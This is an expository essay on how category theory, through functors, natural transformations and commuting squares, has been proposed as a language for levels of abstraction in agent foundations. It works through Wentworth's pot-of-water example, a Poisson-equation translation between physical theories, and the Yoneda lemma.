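# Category theory as a language for abstraction levels and real-world systems in agent foundations

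## Abstraction levels, embedded agents and the categorical vocabulary

Agent foundations is a theoretical field, close to AI safety, that tries to define mathematically what an agent is and how it can reason about a world it belongs to. An agent needs simplified descriptions of the world, often several at once, and researchers have not settled how a simplified description relates to a detailed one. Since about 2020, several researchers have approached this problem with category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes things by the arrows between them rather than by what they consist of.

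### Agents inside the world they model

An *embedded agent* is part of the world it models and so is smaller than that world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the idea in *Embedded Agency* through two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she wants to change. She has no screen or controller, and she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of the environment because it contains her.

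Most theory of rational action describes an agent like Alexei, who is separate from his environment. The usual example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal learner. AIXI assigns a probability to every computable environment, with higher probabilities for those that shorter programs generate. It rules out environments that contradict its observations and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so it does not appear in the environments it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains why this matters when two AIXIs share a world. AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. An environment that contains a second AIXI is outside that class, so theorems that assume the true environment is in the class no longer apply.

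Even if every hypothesis on the list is false, a Bayesian who gives a hypothesis h the prior probability π(h) will never fall behind h in predictive score by more than log(1/π(h)). This guarantee covers only prediction. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the learner's probabilities may oscillate forever and that it may get the causal structure wrong. They allow that an agent smaller than the universe might know the exact physics and the starting state. But it could work out the consequences only very roughly, whereas a standard Bayesian knows all the consequences of its beliefs.

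So Emmy needs high-level models, with tables and chairs in them instead of atoms. She probably needs several, and a way to switch to a finer one when a coarse one is not good enough. The models will not match perfectly and may contradict each other. Sometimes this is harmless, because the coarse model was only an approximation, and sometimes it means one of the models is wrong. Standard probability theory gives little guidance on which case applies. This matters for goals as well as beliefs, since the things humans value seem to exist only in high-level models.

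### A street map and its city

In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019), John Wentworth claimed that the problems of embedded agency mostly reduce to problems of *abstraction*. He offered this as an intuition and did not try to prove it. An abstraction maps a detailed description to a coarser one, keeping only some of the information. Wentworth's main example is a street map of New York. The cartographer leaves out potholes, street widths, water mains and building facades, but keeps distances and connections. A reader can find the distance from Times Square to the Metropolitan Museum by measuring between their symbols and applying the scale.

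A full survey of a city's streets and a printed map describe the same city at different levels. The survey is the *low-level model* and the map is the *high-level model*, because the survey contains everything needed to draw the map, while the map omits details, such as potholes, that can't be recovered from it. Wentworth stresses in *Cartographic Processes* (2019) that the two agree because people, equipment and computations produced the map from the streets. An embedded agent also makes its maps through a process of this kind, which takes place inside the territory being mapped.

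A later post, *What is Abstraction?* (2019), describes how to build an abstract model of a system by choosing a class of queries about it, keeping exactly the information that bears on them, and discarding the rest. In the simplest version, the abstract model is just the list of probabilities that the detailed model assigns to the queries. For a gas in a box, the temperature, number of particles and volume are enough to predict the pressure, so the positions of the particles can be discarded.

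Wentworth recognized that if the queries can be chosen afterwards to fit whatever information the map contains, then anything is an abstract map of anything. He proposed fixing this with "natural abstractions", large families of queries that all need roughly the same information, but in 2019 this was a hunch with examples and no theorem. When a commenter asked whether an encrypted summary still counts as an abstraction, Wentworth replied that his definition ignored how much computation was required.

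He also asked how to use several maps together. A construction crew deciding where to dig needs both the street map and the water-main map, and must translate questions from one to the other without changing their meaning. An account of abstraction therefore has to cover the translations between descriptions and what happens when one translation follows another. Category theory is largely about this kind of composition, with arrows representing the translations.

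### Categories, morphisms and commutative diagrams

A *category* is a collection of objects and of *morphisms*, or arrows, between them. Fong and Spivak, in *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (2018), give the standard definition. Each morphism f : X → Y has a start and an end. Two morphisms f : X → Y and g : Y → Z compose to a morphism f ; g from X to Z, which means "first f, then g" (many texts write g ∘ f for the same thing). Every object X has an identity morphism id_X. Two laws hold:

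- (f ; g) ; h = f ; (g ; h), so brackets do not matter;
- id_X ; f = f = f ; id_Y, so composing with an identity changes nothing.

A category can have airports as objects and itineraries as morphisms. Composing two itineraries means flying one after the other, and the identity at an airport is staying there for free. A modeller who cares only about endpoints and total price can count two itineraries as the same morphism when they agree on both. Suppose New York to Atlanta costs $120 and Atlanta to Los Angeles $180, while New York to Las Vegas costs $90 and Las Vegas to Los Angeles $210. Both routes cost $300, so they are equal in this category. The four airports and four flights therefore form a *commutative diagram*, in which any two paths with the same start and end compose to the same morphism.

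Composition must preserve equality, so a modeller can count two itineraries as equal only if they remain equal when the same connection is added to both. Comparing itineraries by price rounded to the nearest hundred dollars fails this test. A $40 flight and a $10 flight between the same airports both round to $0, so they would count as equal. Adding a $30 connection to each gives totals of $70 and $40, which round to $100 and $0. The rounded description is reasonable for many purposes, but it does not give a category.

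Divisibility gives a very different kind of category. The objects are the positive integers, and there is exactly one morphism n → m when m divides n. The arrows 12 → 6 and 6 → 2 compose to give 12 → 2. Each arrow represents the fact that one number divides another, not a function between them. There is at most one arrow from any number to another, so every diagram in this category commutes.

### Two ways to present a category

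Mathematicians usually begin with categories whose objects are sets with some structure and whose morphisms are the functions that preserve it, such as continuous maps between topological spaces. Two morphisms are equal when they are the same function, so equality does not have to be defined separately.

The other presentation starts from a graph. The morphisms are paths along its arrows, including a zero-length path at each point, and the modeller lists which paths count as equal. *Ologisms* (2017) gives the formal definition, which takes all the paths and divides by the smallest equivalence relation that contains the chosen equations and respects composition. For example, a square of four arrows with no equations has ten morphisms: four zero-length paths, four single arrows and two routes from one corner to the opposite corner. If the modeller sets the two routes equal, the category has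 nine morphisms.

Both presentations define the same thing, since one can turn any category into a graph with an arrow for each morphism and an equation for each composite. The choice still matters to people who model real systems. In a physics simulation, the modeller already has a space of states and functions on it, and can start from the functions. Someone modelling a company or a transport network has to choose the arrows, and with the path version they must write down every equation they rely on. Fong and Spivak use a staff database in which one arrow sends each employee to a manager and another sends each employee to a department. The rule that people work in their manager's department is the equation Manager ; WorksIn = WorksIn. This is a claim about the company, and it is false if even one employee is on loan to another department.

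Neither version records what the objects are. In *Category theory*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, Mark Chimes compares a category to a program's interface, which shows what goes in, what comes out and how the pieces connect, but not what is inside. He considers this the approach's strength, because a theorem proved from the arrows holds for every structure with the same arrows. He also grants that a category sometimes contains too little information for the purpose at hand.

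### Functors and natural transformations

A *functor* F from a category C to a category D maps each object X of C to an object F(X) of D, and each morphism f : X → Y in C to a morphism F(f) : F(X) → F(Y) in D. It preserves identities and composition, so F(id_X) = id_F(X) and F(f ; g) = F(f) ; F(g).

Prices define a functor from the airport category to a category D that has a single object, the real numbers as morphisms, and addition as composition. The functor sends every airport to the one object and every itinerary to its price. Both conditions hold because staying put goes to 0 and the price of a combined trip is the sum of the two prices. This functor is already an abstraction, since it keeps the prices of trips but discards the places. Fong and Spivak give another airline example: one database lists economy and first-class seats separately, a second lists only seats, and a functor sends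 both kinds of seat in the first to the single kind in the second.

A *natural transformation* leads from one functor to another. Given two functors F and G from C to D, it consists of one morphism α_X : F(X) → G(X) for each object X of C, such that for every morphism f : X → Y the following square commutes:

```
              α_X
     F(X) ----------> G(X)
      |                |
 F(f) |                | G(f)
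      v                v
     F(Y) ----------> G(Y)
              α_Y
```

Going across and then down from F(X) gives the same morphism to G(Y) as going down and then across, that is, α_X ; G(f) = F(f) ; α_Y.

The airport example shows how strict this condition is. Let F be the old price list and G a new one. Composition is addition, so a natural transformation is a number α for each airport such that G(f) = F(f) + α_Y − α_X for every itinerary f from X to Y. Suppose α is 0 for New York, 20 for Atlanta and 50 for Los Angeles. The new list must then add $20 to New York–Atlanta, $30 to Atlanta–Los Angeles and $50 to any route from New York to Los Angeles. Whatever the values of α, every round trip must cost the same as before. If the airline doubles all its fares, round trips become more expensive, so no choice of α makes the squares commute.

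The same naturality condition holds automatically in the divisibility category of the integers. Multiplication by ten is a functor from this category to itself, because if m divides n then 10m divides 10n. Since n always divides 10n, there is an arrow from 10n to n for every n, and these arrows form a natural transformation from multiplication by ten to the identity functor. We don't need to check the squares because, as Fong and Spivak point out, the naturality condition is always satisfied in a category with at most one arrow between any two objects.

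For levels of description, F is the detailed model, G is the coarse model, α is the abstraction from one to the other, and f is a change to the system, such as stirring a pot of water. The square commutes if applying the change in the detailed model and then summarising gives the same result as summarising first and then applying the change in the coarse model. For the pot of water, the detailed model describes the molecules and the coarse model describes the average flow. Researchers have drawn related squares with coalgebras, which describe systems that change state, and in Markov categories, whose arrows behave like random processes.

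### The hope, and three questions to put to it

The hope is that category theory can provide one exact language for every level of description and for the maps between levels. *Categories* (2019), a blog post for beginners, makes the strong claim that the simple rules any model should follow are exactly the rules that define a category. Max Collard's *Changing minds* treats the world-model of a person or other embodied entity as a category, with concepts as objects and the known relations between them as morphisms, and uses functors to connect one such model with another. Outside agent foundations, John Baez called for new mathematics of the biosphere and the climate, and more than 100 mathematicians have joined him in using category theory to model real-world systems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place* (2026).

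Three questions help to judge any particular proposal.

A commuting square is an exact equation, but most useful abstractions are approximate. Wentworth's list includes a logic gate on a chip, where 0.01 and 0.02 volts both count as zero and noise occasionally produces the wrong output. He regards the exact abstractions of mathematics and programming as an unusual corner case. The rounded air fares failed for the same reason, since small errors add up under composition.

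Defining an abstraction as a functor does not exclude bad abstractions, which is Wentworth's worry about after-the-fact queries in another setting. Every category has a functor to the category with one object and one morphism. This functor preserves identities and composition but discards all distinctions between objects and between morphisms, so "an abstraction is a functor" cannot be the whole definition. A categorical definition can also fit things with different meanings. Fong and Spivak consider a single object with one arrow s and the equation s ; s = s. This fits the function that takes each US citizen to the president, the one that takes each whole number above 1 to its smallest prime factor, and the one that takes each arithmetic expression to its value.

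**Does category theory yield new results?** In *Applied category theory*, the mathematician John D. Cook calls many reported applications "post hoc glosses", restatements of what people already knew. His exceptions include the design of LINQ, Microsoft's query language for programmers. He has also worked on projects where category theory caught errors, much as checking units does in engineering. Moving records between databases is another possible exception. By common estimate, more than half of such projects fail. Fong and Spivak argue that treating schemas as categories lets one prove before the move that the data will fit the new schema and satisfy its rules.

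Pure mathematics has a cleaner example, the *universal property*, which describes an object as the best solution to a stated problem. A product of X and Y is an object with arrows to both, such that any other object with arrows to both has exactly one compatible arrow to it. The product of two sets is the set of pairs. In the divisibility category, with arrows from numbers to their divisors, the product of 12 and 18 is their least common multiple, 36. A short proof using only the arrows shows that any two solutions are isomorphic in exactly one compatible way, and it applies to both sets and integers. A categorical definition of abstraction would be useful if it had a similar theorem about maps and cities.

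## A pot of water: linking a microscopic and a macroscopic model

The pot of water comes from an introduction to category theory for beginners that Wentworth published in February 2020, soon after his first posts on abstraction. Chimes's wiki entry lists it as *Category Theory Without the Baggage*. Wentworth had given up on the subject a couple of times, but he tried again because people he thought smart kept telling him it was powerful, in ways that sounded close to his own research. The pot is his main example of how a detailed model relates to a coarse one, and it is simple enough to show exactly what a commuting square requires.

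### Two descriptions of one pot

The detailed description gives the position and momentum of every molecule in the water. A cook can boil the water, cool it, stir it, add salt or wait a few seconds, and each operation takes the water from one state to another. Wentworth makes this into a category by the path method, with states as objects, operations as arrows, and sequences of operations as paths.

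He then has to choose which paths count as equal. In physics the present state usually contains everything that matters, so a physicist would equate any two paths with the same start and end, as in the divisibility category. Wentworth treats such paths as distinct to make the example more general. For instance, heating the water, cooling it and heating it again results in a higher gas bill than heating it once, even if both end in the same state.

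A litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, so nobody can compute with the microscopic model directly. A macroscopic model divides the pot into small cells and records only the average velocity, temperature and chemical composition in each. In this model, the cook's stirring is a total force on each cell instead of a force on each molecule, and boiling is a flow of heat.

Wentworth puts both models into one larger category and adds an arrow from each microstate to the macrostate that summarises it. He requires the square described earlier to commute exactly, so stirring and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then stirring. There is one such square for each operation in each state, and joining squares end to end gives a square for every sequence of operations.

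Ashe Vazquez Nuñez explains the appeal of such squares in *Why Natural Transformations* (2026) by comparing them with continuous functions. Applying a continuous function to the limit of a sequence gives the same result as applying it to each term and then taking the limit, so a mathematician can do whichever is easier. Similarly, the squares would let someone calculate the pot's temperature after an hour of boiling and stirring entirely in the fluid model.

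### Functors as pattern matches

Wentworth explains functors by comparing them to text search. A functor picks out a part of one category that has the form of another, the way a search pattern picks out pieces of text that have a certain form. When searching a category, the pattern is another category, and each match is a functor.

A pattern with a single arrow between two objects matches a path of any length, just as a search for flights from New York to Los Angeles returns routes with a stop. If the path has length zero, both objects in the pattern map to the same object in the target. The definition allows this, since a functor may collapse several things into one but never breaks connections (Milewski, 2015, *Natural Transformations*).

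A natural transformation is a match for a larger pattern, which Wentworth builds in four steps:

1. Take any category and call it the system.
2. Make a copy of it and call the copy the model.
3. Add an arrow from each object of the system to its copy.
4. For every path in the system from X to Y, set two routes from X to the copy of Y equal. One follows the path and then crosses to the model, and the other crosses first and then follows the copied path.

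In the earlier notation, the part of the match that covers the system is the functor F, the part that covers the model is the functor G, and the crossing arrows are the morphisms α_X.

For the pot, the copy in step 2 has one object for every microstate, while the fluid model has far fewer states. Wentworth asks whether the pot is still a true natural transformation. It is, because a match may send several objects to one. Microstates that agree on every cell's averages have separate copies in the pattern, and the match sends them all to a single macrostate.

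### What the commuting squares require

Write p(s) for the macrostate that summarises the microstate s. Let stir be the microscopic operation and stir′ its macroscopic counterpart. The squares require p(stir(s)) = stir′(p(s)) for every microstate s. Now suppose that two microstates s and t have the same macrostate, so p(s) = p(t). Then

p(stir(s)) = stir′(p(s)) = stir′(p(t)) = p(stir(t)).

So microstates that share a macrostate must still share one after stirring or any other operation. The rounded air fares broke this rule. Conversely, if stirring never separates two microstates with the same macrostate, we can define stir′ by picking any microstate with the given macrostate, stirring it and summarising the result, because every choice gives the same macrostate.

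The condition carries over from single operations to sequences. If boiling and stirring both satisfy it, so does boiling followed by stirring, because two microstates that agree at the start still agree after the first step and therefore after the second. So a modeller needs to check the condition only once for each operation, however long the sequence.

This derivation assumes that stir′ is a single operation with one result for each macrostate. Wentworth's category does not record this. Its objects are individual states, so stirring from s and stirring from t are separate arrows, and nothing marks them as the same operation. A match could send them to arrows that start at the same macrostate and end at different ones, and every square would still commute. Under the physicist's rule, the squares commute automatically, as in the divisibility category.

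The presentation with sets and functions avoids this problem. It uses a category with a single object and one arrow for each sequence of operations. The functor F sends the object to the set of all microstates and sends stirring to one function on that set. The functor G does the same with macrostates. A natural transformation from F to G is then a single function p, and the condition on microstates follows.

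### A pot with two molecules

We can test the condition with only two molecules. Let a microstate be the pair of their energies, and let the macrostate be their mean energy, m. The microstates (1, 3) and (3, 1) both have m = 2.

| Operation | (1, 3) becomes | (3, 1) becomes | New means | Macroscopic operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 to each energy | (3, 5) | (5, 3) | 4 and 4 | m becomes m + 2 |
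| Double both energies | (2, 6) | (6, 2) | 4 and 4 | m becomes 2m |
| Swap the energies | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 2 and 2 | m stays the same |
| Double the first energy | (2, 3) | (6, 1) | 2.5 and 3.5 | none |

The last operation has no macroscopic version, because it would have to turn a mean of 2 into both 2.5 and 3.5. A modeller can fix this by also keeping the first molecule's energy, a. Doubling it then takes the pair (a, m) to (2a, m + a/2), which is a function. But a and m together determine the second energy, 2m − a, so this summary discards nothing. With a thousand molecules, the same fix would still replace a thousand numbers with two. Whether the mean is a good summary therefore depends on which operations the modeller cares about. A cook, for example, cannot double the energy of one chosen molecule, so a model of cooking can leave that operation out. A macroscopic model with only one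 state makes every square commute, but it discards all information about the energies.

The difficulty with exact equations is clearer with more molecules. Suppose two microstates of a million molecules both have a mean energy of 2, but the first molecule has energy 1 in one microstate and 3 in the other. If we double that molecule's energy, the two new means differ by only 0.000002. The mean is an excellent summary for almost any purpose, yet the square still fails to commute, as it did with two molecules. Real coarse models of fluids are approximate in a similar way. Two pots can have the same averages in every cell and still form their first bubble of steam in different places.

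Wentworth's post requires exact agreement. Replacing "equal" with "nearly equal" would be a substantial change, because errors can grow along a path. For example, after twenty doublings of the first molecule's energy, the two means differ by about 2.1, more than the original mean.

### Is formalising something a result?

Readers argued under the post about what category theory achieves, and Wentworth was among the sceptics. He had recently finished a set of lectures on applied category theory, and he complained that most of the applications consisted of showing that something could be formalised in categorical language and then "not actually doing much with it". He argued that people can't tell whether they have the right definitions until they do something with them. When a reader asked what category theory offers beyond graph theory for problems like the airport example, he admitted that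 he had yet to see a really compelling answer.

Wentworth's own example is open to the same complaint. The condition on microstates can be stated in one line using sets and functions, and a physicist could find it without knowing what a functor is. The rule about sequences is useful but just as easy to prove directly. He draws no further conclusion about water from the squares. Still, his complaint covers only the applications he had seen by then, and he expected applied category theory to become a field in its own right.

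A mathematician who uses category theory all the time in algebraic geometry replied with an objection to Wentworth's talk of "bad definitions", arguing that the usual presentation is perfectly suited to its original purpose. That purpose was to organise structures such as groups, rings and manifolds, where maps that preserve structure are the natural thing to study. Another commenter found this too generous, because a whole community rarely changes its definitions even when better ones exist. A further reply was that algebraists do change theirs, as when schemes replaced older approaches to algebraic geometry within living memory. These arguments about pure mathematics explain why textbooks present category theory as they do, but they give no reason to expect the same definitions to help model a pot of water.

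Another reader felt that Wentworth's path view had thrown away every useful part of category theory. This reader saw categories as abstractions of mathematical structures and argued that one can do category theory without drawing graphs. The pot example partly supports this view, because the version with functions records that stirring is one operation on all states, and the path version loses this unless the modeller puts it back. But the two versions differ only in emphasis, since both define the same categories.

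This reader and Wentworth both thought that people apply category theory to things they already understand. The reader's example was monads, a categorical device in the programming language Haskell, which came from people already committed to a categorical solution. The reader saw this as the nature of the subject, which may clarify a result but rarely produces one. Wentworth wanted that to change. Mathematicians usually treat groups abstractly, while physicists treat them as collections of matrices, tie them to physical symmetries and use them to evaluate integrals. He hoped that paths could do for category theory what matrices had done for groups in physics.

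A commenter offered a more practical defence, reporting that some ideas could not be put into categorical form and that this was a "huge red flag" which helped to find errors quickly. The comment gave no example, but doubling one molecule's energy would serve as one. The square fails there because the mean leaves out something the operation depends on. However, the square also fails for the pot with a million molecules, where the mean works very well. A failed square can therefore be a sign of a mistake or a false alarm, and the diagram alone does not show which.

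When someone in the same exchange asked for substantial examples, the answer was that category theory is far removed from describing a pot of water and helps only indirectly. It helps people learn group theory, which helps with renormalisation theory, which gives insight into systems of many particles, such as a gas out of equilibrium. This is a reasonable argument for teaching category theory to physicists, but it isn't evidence that we can learn anything new about molecules and fluids from Wentworth's squares.

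### Wentworth's later work on abstraction

Chimes's entry lists one more post in Wentworth's series, *Paths of Computation State* (September 2020), which is about the order of steps in a calculation. If a program needs both x + y and x + 3, it can compute either sum first, and the two orders are paths that form a square. A compiler might count two paths as equal when they start and end in the same state and need the same maximum number of memory cells. Unlike rounding, this rule respects composition, because the maximum for a combined path is the larger of the two maxima. Wentworth thought constructions that compress many equivalent paths might be useful to a compiler, but he did not supply one.

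He had also planned a post on the Yoneda lemma, a theorem which implies that the arrows into an object determine it up to isomorphism. When a reader later asked about the post, he said he still hadn't got around to it. The wiki entry lists posts up to April 2026, with no third part among them.

Meanwhile, he continued his work on abstraction using probabilities and causal models. LessWrong lists a post of his on causal abstraction from December 2019, before the pot-of-water example, so he was already using this approach before he gave up on categories. A grant from the Long-Term Future Fund supported *Abstraction 2020*, a sequence of posts working towards a theory of abstraction for embedded agents.

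In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth starts with random variables and a rule for which are near each other. An abstraction keeps only the information relevant to variables far away. For example, someone driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the Los Angeles part of the trip without the details of the route through the Bay Area. They need only the choice of highway for the middle leg and a rough arrival time.

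*Public Static*, from June 2020, connects this idea with his earlier worry about queries chosen after the fact. A useful abstraction needs an efficient way to tell which queries it can answer without trying each one, and distance provides such a rule. The definition by distance also offers a way to look for a summary, whereas the squares test one that somebody has already proposed, such as the mean energy of two molecules.

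Wentworth used the same definition when addressing category theorists in his slides for *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021), a Topos Institute summit on using applied category theory for important problems, including the need many AI safety researchers felt for better abstractions. The slides describe abstraction as a summary of the information in one chunk of the world that is relevant far away, and add that in practice one can choose the chunks so that these summaries have few dimensions. His approach had trouble with approximation too, and *Natural Latents*, a later post, presents a framework meant to handle it.

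## The Poisson equation: can morphisms carry what an abstraction means?

The squares for the pot of water connect a detailed model with a coarse one. A commenter on LessWrong suggested using natural transformations to connect different areas of physics that obey the same equation. The comment answered *On the role of abstraction in mathematics*, a post in which a mathematics undergraduate asked why very abstract ideas such as Hilbert spaces yield concrete results about the physical world. The student was a Platonist, who believed that mathematical objects exist independently of us, and argued that these ideas would be extremely unlikely to succeed in physics if mathematicians had simply made them up.

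### The proposal and two doubts about it

The commenter starts with one domain of the territory, LessWrong's term for the world itself as opposed to our maps of it. A map of this domain loses detail but preserves the rules that govern it. A second domain may have a map to the same target, and functors and natural transformations then relate the maps. In the commenter's example, electrostatics, fluid dynamics and Newtonian gravity all map to the Poisson equation. The commenter considers such abstractions useful because an embedded agent has limited resources and gains from models that cover many domains.

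The student objected that defining abstraction as a natural transformation seemed circular, since a natural transformation is itself abstract. The commenter replied that the world is partly predictable, so parts of it can hold models of it. On this account, the procedure for building one model sometimes also works for another, and these common procedures let an agent compress its models further. To the agent, they feel like mathematical abstractions. The commenter said that category theory only describes this process and does not define abstraction. The student accepted the reply, and it does answer the objection, since a linguist can describe English grammar in English. But the reply is weaker than the original comment, which proposed defining an abstraction as a natural transformation. Wentworth also doubted that category theory could describe the process accurately.

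When the commenter mentioned the idea again under Wentworth's introduction to category theory, Wentworth liked it and asked what the Poisson example would look like in detail. He had struggled to express real-world abstractions of this kind in categorical language, and was unsure "whether morphism relationships are enough to represent all the semantics", meaning everything the symbols stand for. The commenter answered that they were trying to write it up better. Later, replying to *Abstractions as morphisms between (co)algebras*, a post that defines abstractions by commuting squares, they linked back to the original comment and wished they had the background to formalise it. They doubted that such diagrams lead to anything actionable, but still thought category theory was a good framework for the examples.

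### Three theories with one schema

We can't test the proposal as stated, because the commenter's maps have the same target but different sources, and a natural transformation requires functors that share both. We can fix this by reversing the maps, so that the shared equation becomes the source category and each theory becomes a functor out of it.

The Poisson equation relates a potential, such as voltage, to the sources that produce it, such as electric charges. It uses the Laplacian, ∇², which compares the value at a point with the average over nearby points and is positive where that average is higher. Up to a constant factor, the Laplacian of the potential equals the density of the sources.

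Let the starting category, or *schema*, have two objects, Potential and Source, and one non-identity morphism, L : Potential → Source. A functor from this schema to the category of vector spaces and linear maps assigns a vector space to each object and a linear map between those spaces to L. For all three theories, both spaces can be the smooth functions on three-dimensional space, and only the linear map differs. In the table, ε0 is the electric constant and G is Newton's gravitational constant.

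| Theory | Potential | Source | L becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrostatics | voltage | charge density | −ε0∇² |
| Newtonian gravity | gravitational potential | mass density | ∇²/(4πG) |
| Steady flow of an incompressible fluid without rotation | velocity potential | rate at which taps and drains add or remove fluid | ∇² |

We can now look for a natural transformation from electrostatics to gravity. Suppose it multiplies every voltage by a number k and every charge density by a number c. The square is

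```
                      × k
     voltages  ------------------>  gravitational potentials
        |                                  |
 −ε0∇²  |                                  |  ∇²/(4πG)
        v                                  v
     charges   ------------------>  masses
                      × c
```

Going down and then across takes a voltage V to −cε0∇²V, while going across and then down takes it to k∇²V/(4πG). These agree for every V exactly when c = −k/(4πGε0). If k is not zero, we can undo both multiplications by dividing, so the natural transformation is a *natural isomorphism*, meaning that each of its morphisms has an inverse.

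The formula holds for a single charged ball. At distance r from its centre, a ball with charge q produces the voltage q/(4πε0r). The translation turns this voltage into the potential kq/(4πε0r) and the charge into the mass m = −kq/(4πGε0). Newton's formula for the potential of a mass, −Gm/r, also gives kq/(4πε0r) for this m.

The translation also carries theorems. Newton proved by geometry that a spherical shell of uniform density exerts no gravitational force on anything inside it. The same result follows from the Poisson equation and the symmetry of the shell, so it holds for a uniformly charged shell too. Physicists made such transfers long before category theory existed, by noticing that two equations have the same form. The functors add a precise statement of what the two theories share, which lets us check whether the list is complete.

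### Mass has only one sign

The list is incomplete because the functor for gravity allows negative masses. Suppose we require mass density to be non-negative everywhere and keep only the gravitational potentials that come from such densities. Non-negative densities do not form a vector space, since multiplying one by −1 makes it negative, so the functors must now map to the category of sets and functions.

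If all charges were positive, the translation would still work after this change, because any negative k makes c positive. But real matter contains charges of both signs. If a positively charged ball sits next to a negatively charged one, any nonzero c gives one of them a negative mass. So c must be 0, which means k = 0. The square still commutes then, but the translation sends every arrangement of charges to empty space, so it is no longer an isomorphism.

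We can still translate in the other direction, from gravity to electrostatics, by turning every mass density into a positive charge density. This loses nothing, so every problem about gravity has an electrical counterpart. But a pair of opposite charges has no counterpart in gravity, because mass density can't be negative. Both signs of charge do have counterparts in fluid flow. Multiplying voltages by −1 and charge densities by 1/ε0 turns the electric field into the velocity of the fluid, positive charges into taps and negative charges into drains.

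Whether gravity and electrostatics are "the same abstraction" depends on which facts about them the functors include. A linear map makes them isomorphic, unless the functors also include the restriction on the sign of mass. We can use category theory to answer the question once we have chosen the facts, but not to decide which facts to choose.

### The translation or the schema?

The original comment left open which part of this construction is the abstraction. It suggested first that an abstraction is a category, then that it is a natural transformation. It also mentioned the *functor category*, whose objects are functors and whose morphisms are the natural transformations between them. The worked example gives a reason to choose among these.

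A natural isomorphism discards no information. It translates between two theories at the same level, such as electrostatics and gravity, neither of which is a coarse version of the other. The natural transformation in the pot of water example did discard information, because it went from molecules to averages. In the Poisson case, the schema is a better candidate for the abstraction, since it contains what the three theories share and leaves out what the potentials and sources are made of. Milewski similarly describes functors as different realisations of one blueprint, and natural transformations as a way to compare those realisations.

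This reading also matches a comment under *What is Abstraction?*, apparently by the same person, which objected that Wentworth's definition covered ordinary modelling. The comment defined an abstraction as a model that works in many different domains, as addition works for numbers, strings of text and sheep. Mathematicians often use the word this way. The entry *abstraction* on nLab, a category theory wiki, treats abstraction and generalisation as the same basic tactic, which makes a result apply more widely and clarifies what it depends on.

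William Lawvere had developed the mathematics for this in his 1963 thesis, under the name *functorial semantics*. In his approach, a theory is a category, a model of the theory is a functor from it to the category of sets, and a natural transformation is a structure-preserving map between two models. For example, a theory of addition has an object M, an arrow M × M → M for combining two things, and an arrow that picks out a neutral element. It also has equations under which brackets do not matter and combining with the neutral element changes nothing. The functor sends M to a set, and must send M × M to the set of pairs of that set's elements.

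Whole numbers with addition and zero form one model. Strings of letters form another, with joining as the operation and the empty string as the neutral element. Taking a string's length gives a natural transformation from strings to numbers. Joining "cat" and "fish" gives a seven-letter string, and adding their lengths also gives 3 + 4 = 7. Length does not record which letters a string contains, so this natural transformation is an abstraction from a detailed model to a coarse one. The theory of addition is also an abstraction, in the commenter's sense of something that works across domains. Both senses are legitimate, and confusion arises only from using one word for both.

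David Spivak applied functorial semantics to databases. A schema is a category whose objects are tables and whose arrows are columns that refer to other tables, and a functor from the schema to the category of sets fills in the rows. Two companies that use the same staff schema have two functors. A natural transformation from one to the other matches each employee of the first company with an employee of the second, and each department with a department, so that matched employees work in matched departments.

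The Poisson schema has two objects and one arrow, and so does the schema for a staff database in which each employee has a department. The names "Potential" and "Source" help a human reader, but we could replace them with "Employee" and "Department" without changing the category. If the abstraction is the Poisson equation, this schema is too general, because nothing in it refers to space or to the Laplacian.

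A richer schema would come closer. We could add arrows for moving and rotating the whole system, with an equation for each requiring that moving the potential and then computing the source gives the same result as computing the source and then moving it. If we also require L to be a linear differential operator that uses at most second derivatives and sends constant potentials to zero, only multiples of ∇² remain. This supports the view that relations determine meaning, because symmetry picks out the Laplacian without our having to name it. However, the result assumes that the functor sends the new arrows to actual movements in space. A functor that sent them all to the identity would also satisfy the equations, but it would leave L almost unrestricted.

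### Knowing an object by its arrows

The strongest mathematical support for describing things by their relations comes from the *Yoneda lemma*. For any object X in a category, composing with an arrow B → A turns each arrow from A to X into an arrow from B to X. Suppose that, for every object A, the arrows from A to X can be matched one to one with the arrows from A to another object Y, and that the matching respects this composition. The lemma then implies that X and Y are isomorphic.

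The proof starts with the identity id_X, which is an arrow into X. The matching sends it to some arrow f : X → Y. Any other arrow h : A → X equals h ; id_X, so the matching must send it to h ; f. The reverse matching gives an arrow g : Y → X in the same way. Matching id_X forwards and then backwards returns id_X, so f ; g = id_X. The same argument starting from Y gives g ; f = id_Y.

*The territory is isomorphic to an equivalence class of its maps* reproduces a thread in which the mathematician Jonathan Gorard applies this idea to science. He argues that every observation depends on some theory, so we can discuss reality only relative to models, each of which omits some features. But he claims that reality contains no more information than all the models consistent with our observations together with the relations between them, much as a category can be recovered from all its representations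 by sets. He considers the view testable because, if it is right, the relations between all the words for "apple" in all languages should be enough to reconstruct the concept of an apple.

The comparison is suggestive, but the Yoneda lemma assumes a category that already contains X and every arrow into it, while an embedded agent has only a limited set of maps. A comment on the thread describes the more realistic case, in which an observer chooses some measuring devices and records all the ways each device maps into the object under study. Poorly chosen devices can miss important differences. If our only device for studying geometric spaces is a single point, we learn just how many points each space has. We then can't distinguish a line from a plane, because they have equally many points.

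Even a complete set of arrows leaves something out. *Intuitive introduction to Abstract Nonsense* illustrates this with an arcade game. One screen shows every set with its elements and every function between sets. Another shows the same network with each set reduced to an unlabeled dot and each function to an unlabeled arrow. The player has to work out which dot is which set.

The player can start by looking for a dot that receives exactly one arrow from every dot. It must represent a set with one element, because a function into such a set has only one possible value. The player can then count the arrows from this dot to any other. There are three to {Canada, USA, Mexico}, one for each country, so the player can learn how many elements each set has, although the dots contain no elements. But the player can never find out whether a dot for a two-element set represents {1, 2} or {3, 4}, because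 swapping them would leave the network unchanged.

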